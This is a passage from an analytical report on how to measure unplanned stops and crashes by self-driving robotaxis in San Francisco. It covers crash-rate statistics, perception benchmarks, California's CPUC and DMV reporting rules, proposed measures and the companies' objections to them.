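Jang addresses stopping in traffic more directly by examining what the self-driving car was doing at the moment of impact. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash reports by type, then compared 828 of them with a national sample of crashes of human-driven vehicles. When vehicles on crossing paths collided, the self-driving vehicle was stationary in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65 and 6 percent.

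This pattern could come from cars that freeze partway across a junction, as Cruise's did in the left-turn crash, or from cars that were waiting correctly when another driver cut a corner. The figures are also shares of crashes, so they don't show how often either happens per mile.

Stranded cars can distort crash statistics too. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the self-driving car was usually the one that got hit. Companies tow a car when it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Researchers who treat towing as a sign of a serious crash will therefore count some minor crashes as serious.

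### What one crash in 123,560 turns can show

Cruise reported one crash of the Geary Boulevard type in 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, or 0.8 per 100,000. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single crash.

Suppose μ is the number of crashes to expect in that many turns. The chance of no crashes is e^−μ, and the chance of exactly one is μ × e^−μ. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the value at which one or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

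1 − e^−μ = 0.025, so μ = 0.025

The upper end is the value at which one crash or none would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

e^−μ × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

Dividing both by 1.2356 gives an interval of about 0.02 to 4.5 crashes per 100,000 turns. The upper end is 220 times the lower, so the count is compatible with both a very safe manoeuvre and a fairly dangerous one.

Cruise then updated the software, so those turns came from a version it no longer used. If the new version made 10,000 turns without a crash, the same method would still allow a true crash rate as high as 37 per 100,000 turns. Cruise would need about 370,000 turns without a crash to lower that limit to 1 per 100,000, and it might well release another update before then.

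Miles driven on earlier software are still partly useful as evidence, because an update usually leaves much of the software unchanged and engineers can replay old drives through the new version. Broad crash rates also seem fairly stable across releases. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68 percent below the human rate, and they note that earlier studies of Waymo and its predecessor, Google's self-driving car project, found similar differences of 55 and 64 percent.

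A single software release can introduce a rare fault, as happened with the articulated bus and school bus faults. A company with a good safety record over 100 million miles may have driven only a few hundred thousand of them on the software version now in its cars. Evaluators need the mileage and incidents for each release as well as the totals.

### Why a perception score doesn't settle it

Engineers can test perception on recorded or simulated scenes without waiting for crashes, but the resulting score counts errors equally even when their consequences differ enormously.

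One common method counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. If the software places a parked car 1.5 metres too far to the left, the detection still passes at two of the four distances. But that error may place the car in the robotaxi's lane, and the planner may then stop for it. The same error on the far side of a car park would not affect the robotaxi's driving.

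Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognized traffic controllers' hand signals almost 97 percent of the time in controlled conditions and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. A car at 25 miles an hour travels about 7 metres in that time. The accuracy score doesn't measure whether a car would obey the signals, or whether the system could tell a police officer from someone waving at a friend.

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests perception and prediction around emergency vehicles, where San Francisco's firefighters had reported much trouble. The researchers linked a traffic simulator to a driving simulator and built seven scenes. In some, drivers move aside for an emergency vehicle. In others, the emergency vehicle crosses a red light or a stop sign, or uses the shoulder to turn right. The researchers ran existing models on these scenes without retraining the models.

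The four lidar detectors did worst when traffic was moving aside, perhaps because the cars were bunched together and off-centre in their lanes. They averaged about 0.42 out of 1 in those scenes, compared with 0.62 in the red-light scenes. For most of the nine prediction methods, the hardest scene was the emergency vehicle crossing a stop-sign junction through cross traffic. Forecasts over the next five seconds from the best of the trained models were off by an average of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for the assumption that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction.

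They also asked five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to label 105 video clips as normal, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate model got 70 percent right. Its other scores imply that it labelled every clip "normal" and so detected none of the near misses or collisions, which the accuracy figure alone would not reveal.

The benchmark has major limitations, most of which Zhu and colleagues state. All the scenes use one map, and the detection and prediction tests use a single recording of each scene. The simulator labels every vehicle as a car, so the detection test doesn't measure whether a detector can recognise a fire engine. The sensors are on the emergency vehicle, not on a car trying to get out of its way. The platform can replay a route without the emergency, but the first release doesn't include those replays, so users can't tell whether the emergency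 made a scene hard. Most importantly for unplanned stops, no planner acts on the detections, so the benchmark can't measure whether a driving system would block a lane.

A more useful test would have a complete driving system control a car that has to yield in the same scenes. Testers could record whether the car got out of the way, where it stopped and for how long, and repeat the test after each software release.

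### What a list of real incidents can and can't do

Tandon and colleagues instead started from real incidents and suggested an improvement for each. Five of the eleven entries in their table involve perception.

The eleven entries are not a representative sample, so they don't show that 45 percent of bad stops come from misperception. Five of them come from a single legislative hearing in 2024, and one concerns a food delivery robot in Hollywood. Another covers all the repeated lane blockages that San Francisco had reported, so one entry stands for hundreds of stops. The categories also omit prediction, which was the confirmed cause of the left-turn crash.

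The labels can also conflict with the suggested fixes. Tandon and colleagues classify an incident in which a car blocked emergency vehicles as a control and planning problem, but they recommend better detection of emergency vehicles, which would improve perception.

They call their table a small sample and blame inconsistent reporting for the gaps. The table works well as a list of situations to test. To work out how common each cause is, you would need a complete set of stops and the cars' logs.

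### What California asked companies to report

In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did not require companies to report details of stopped cars. It received quarterly counts of collisions, citations, complaints, and pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024).

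On 25 May 2023, the commission's staff proposed monthly reports on every minimal risk condition, giving the time, place, company response time and what happened. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only incidents in which someone had to retrieve the car in person. San Francisco wanted a broader rule, and suggested that even a record of every call for remote assistance could help. After the commission approved the expansions that August, San Francisco applied for a rehearing of both decisions, objecting that neither Cruise nor Waymo had to report street interference incidents.

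The commission adopted its reporting rule on 7 November 2024, more than a year after Cruise's driverless cars left the streets. The DMV followed with its own rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes them.

| Rule | What a company must report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
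| CPUC stoppage events | Stops in which the car can't proceed without outside help: details of each one lasting 2 minutes or more, and fleet totals for those of 30 seconds or more | Stops that the car ends by itself |
| DMV immobilisations | Stops in a travel lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely | Stops that end with remote advice |
| DMV braking events | Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second | Cars on a deployment permit, and roads with limits below 35 miles an hour |

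The commission's rule is the broadest. Under it, remote advice counts as outside help, and a stop is timed from the moment the car stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason. Each quarter, companies must report how long each stop of two minutes or more lasted, how it ended, and whether the car blocked a bus, a bike lane, a crosswalk or a fire crew. Companies began collecting data on 1 January 2025 and had to apply the full definition from 1 April.

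How a rule defines a reportable stop can greatly change the count. During the December 2025 power cut, for example, a rule limited to retrievals would have captured the 63 known cases, or about 4 percent of Waymo's 1,593 long stops.

The commission's rule has a bigger gap on misperception, because the minimum list of details for each stop does not include a cause. The staff's 2023 proposal included a written description, but the final list has no equivalent. Staff can change the reporting template, so they could add a field for the cause without a new rule.

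Of the three rules, only the DMV's braking rule requires a company to report how its software classified the object it braked for. This evidence is missing from most of the San Francisco cases. But the rule covers only cars on a testing permit, which excludes Waymo's commercial service. Its speed threshold also excludes most city streets, including Geary Boulevard, where Cruise's car braked in front of the Prius and the limit was 25 miles an hour.

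The DMV now also collects total mileage from both testing and deployed fleets, so it can calculate immobilisations per mile. Companies no longer have to report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, but this loses little information because few of those reports described the event clearly.

Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a company whose car broke a traffic law, starting on 1 January 2026 according to the California State Assembly. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The law sets no penalty for a notice.

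Since 1 July 2026, companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can order a company to direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. An outsider can time both responses, which makes these limits more useful than a general promise to cooperate.

### Measures that would capture the problem

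San Francisco has proposed judging companies partly by their unplanned stops. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) includes charts for stops of more than 2 minutes, stops of more than 15 minutes and vehicle retrievals, alongside injuries and collisions. That is a good start, and regulators could build a fuller set of measures from data that emergency dispatchers and the companies' cars mostly already record.

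| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unplanned stops per 1,000 miles | Count every stop above a set length, including those the car ends by itself, and separate junctions, rail tracks, bus lanes and fire stations from quiet streets |
| Lane-minutes blocked | Multiply the number of lanes blocked by the minutes blocked |
| Time to clear | Give the median and the time exceeded by the slowest 5 percent |
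| Responder delay | Match dispatch records with the car's log and count the minutes a crew lost |
| Needless braking per 1,000 miles | Have reviewers judge a random sample of hard stops from video and logs |
| Missed hazards | Run staged tests on the same software release and give the share of hazards missed |

Comparing the number of stops over time requires mileage data because fleets grow quickly. Self-driving trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA. The number of stops could rise tenfold over that period even if the cars were improving fast.

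No single measure is enough. Suppose that in every 1,000 miles one fleet makes ten stops of one minute each, and another makes a single stop of 20 minutes. The second fleet makes a tenth as many stops but blocks twice as many lane-minutes. On a road busy enough for a queue to form, delay grows with the square of a stop's length, so the second fleet would cause 40 times as much delay.

Averages can also hide the worst stops. If 97 cars clear in one minute and three take an hour, the median is one minute and the mean is under three minutes. A fire chief who saw only those two figures would not know that three cars had blocked a street for an hour.

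Companies should publish needless braking and missed hazards together, for the same software release. Suppose an update cuts needless stops from five to one per 1,000 miles but raises the share of staged hazards the car misses from 2 to 6 percent. The update may simply have raised the braking threshold, but it would look like progress to anyone who saw only the first figure.

Regulators would also need the cause of each stop, taken from the car's log, to learn how many stops come from misperception. A company's written summary is a poor substitute for the log. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party. A language model given the companies' descriptions of those crashes classified the self-driving car as the striking party in only seven.

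### The companies' objections

Companies object that stoppage data is confidential. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for the power cut but told the commission that this did not waive its confidentiality claim over the fleet data in its quarterly reports. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks those reports, notes that they may omit entire tables while the state reviews such claims. In February 2026, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* asked for local authorities to get the number, length and location of stops on request.

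Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since exact trip records could reveal where a passenger lives. The case for withholding a monthly total of blocked lanes is much weaker, because anyone on the pavement can see a stopped car, and a competitor would learn little about Waymo's software from knowing that a car blocked Castro Street for nine minutes.

The companies also dispute what counts as a bad stop. They told the CPUC that the DMV requires cars to be able to reach an MRC, and that reaching one doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Waymo and an industry association warned that the public could misread data on routine stops. This criticism of the 2023 proposal was reasonable, because the proposal would have put a car parked at the kerb in the same category as one stopped on rail tracks. The CPUC partly addressed it by setting time limits and asking what the car had blocked.

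Waymo has raised a harder problem with the final definition, which is whether remote help was "in fact, necessary" for a car to proceed. On a strict reading, the rule may not cover a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while asking for confirmation it doesn't need. Regulators could avoid this question by counting any stop that blocks a lane for two minutes without a traffic reason.

Cruise said that monthly reporting would require extra staff and take time away from improving the service. The commission settled on quarterly reports, which seems a sensible compromise for routine monitoring. But a city dealing with a power cut or a fireworks crowd needs the locations of stopped cars within minutes, which quarterly reports can't provide.

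The companies' best argument is the comparison with human drivers. People double-park, break down and block fire engines every day, and nobody counts those incidents either. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that these technologies should be judged on consistent data from millions of miles, not on overreactions to "a single viral video". He is right about that, because a video of a stranded robotaxi doesn't show that robotaxis block streets more often than people do.

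But his argument is also a good reason to collect the missing data. Researchers could build a baseline for human drivers from traffic cameras, towing records and bus delay logs on the same streets. It should include how long each vehicle blocks traffic, because a delivery driver who blocks a bus can usually come back and move the van. Until that baseline exists, regulators can compare a fleet with its own earlier performance, and one company with another.
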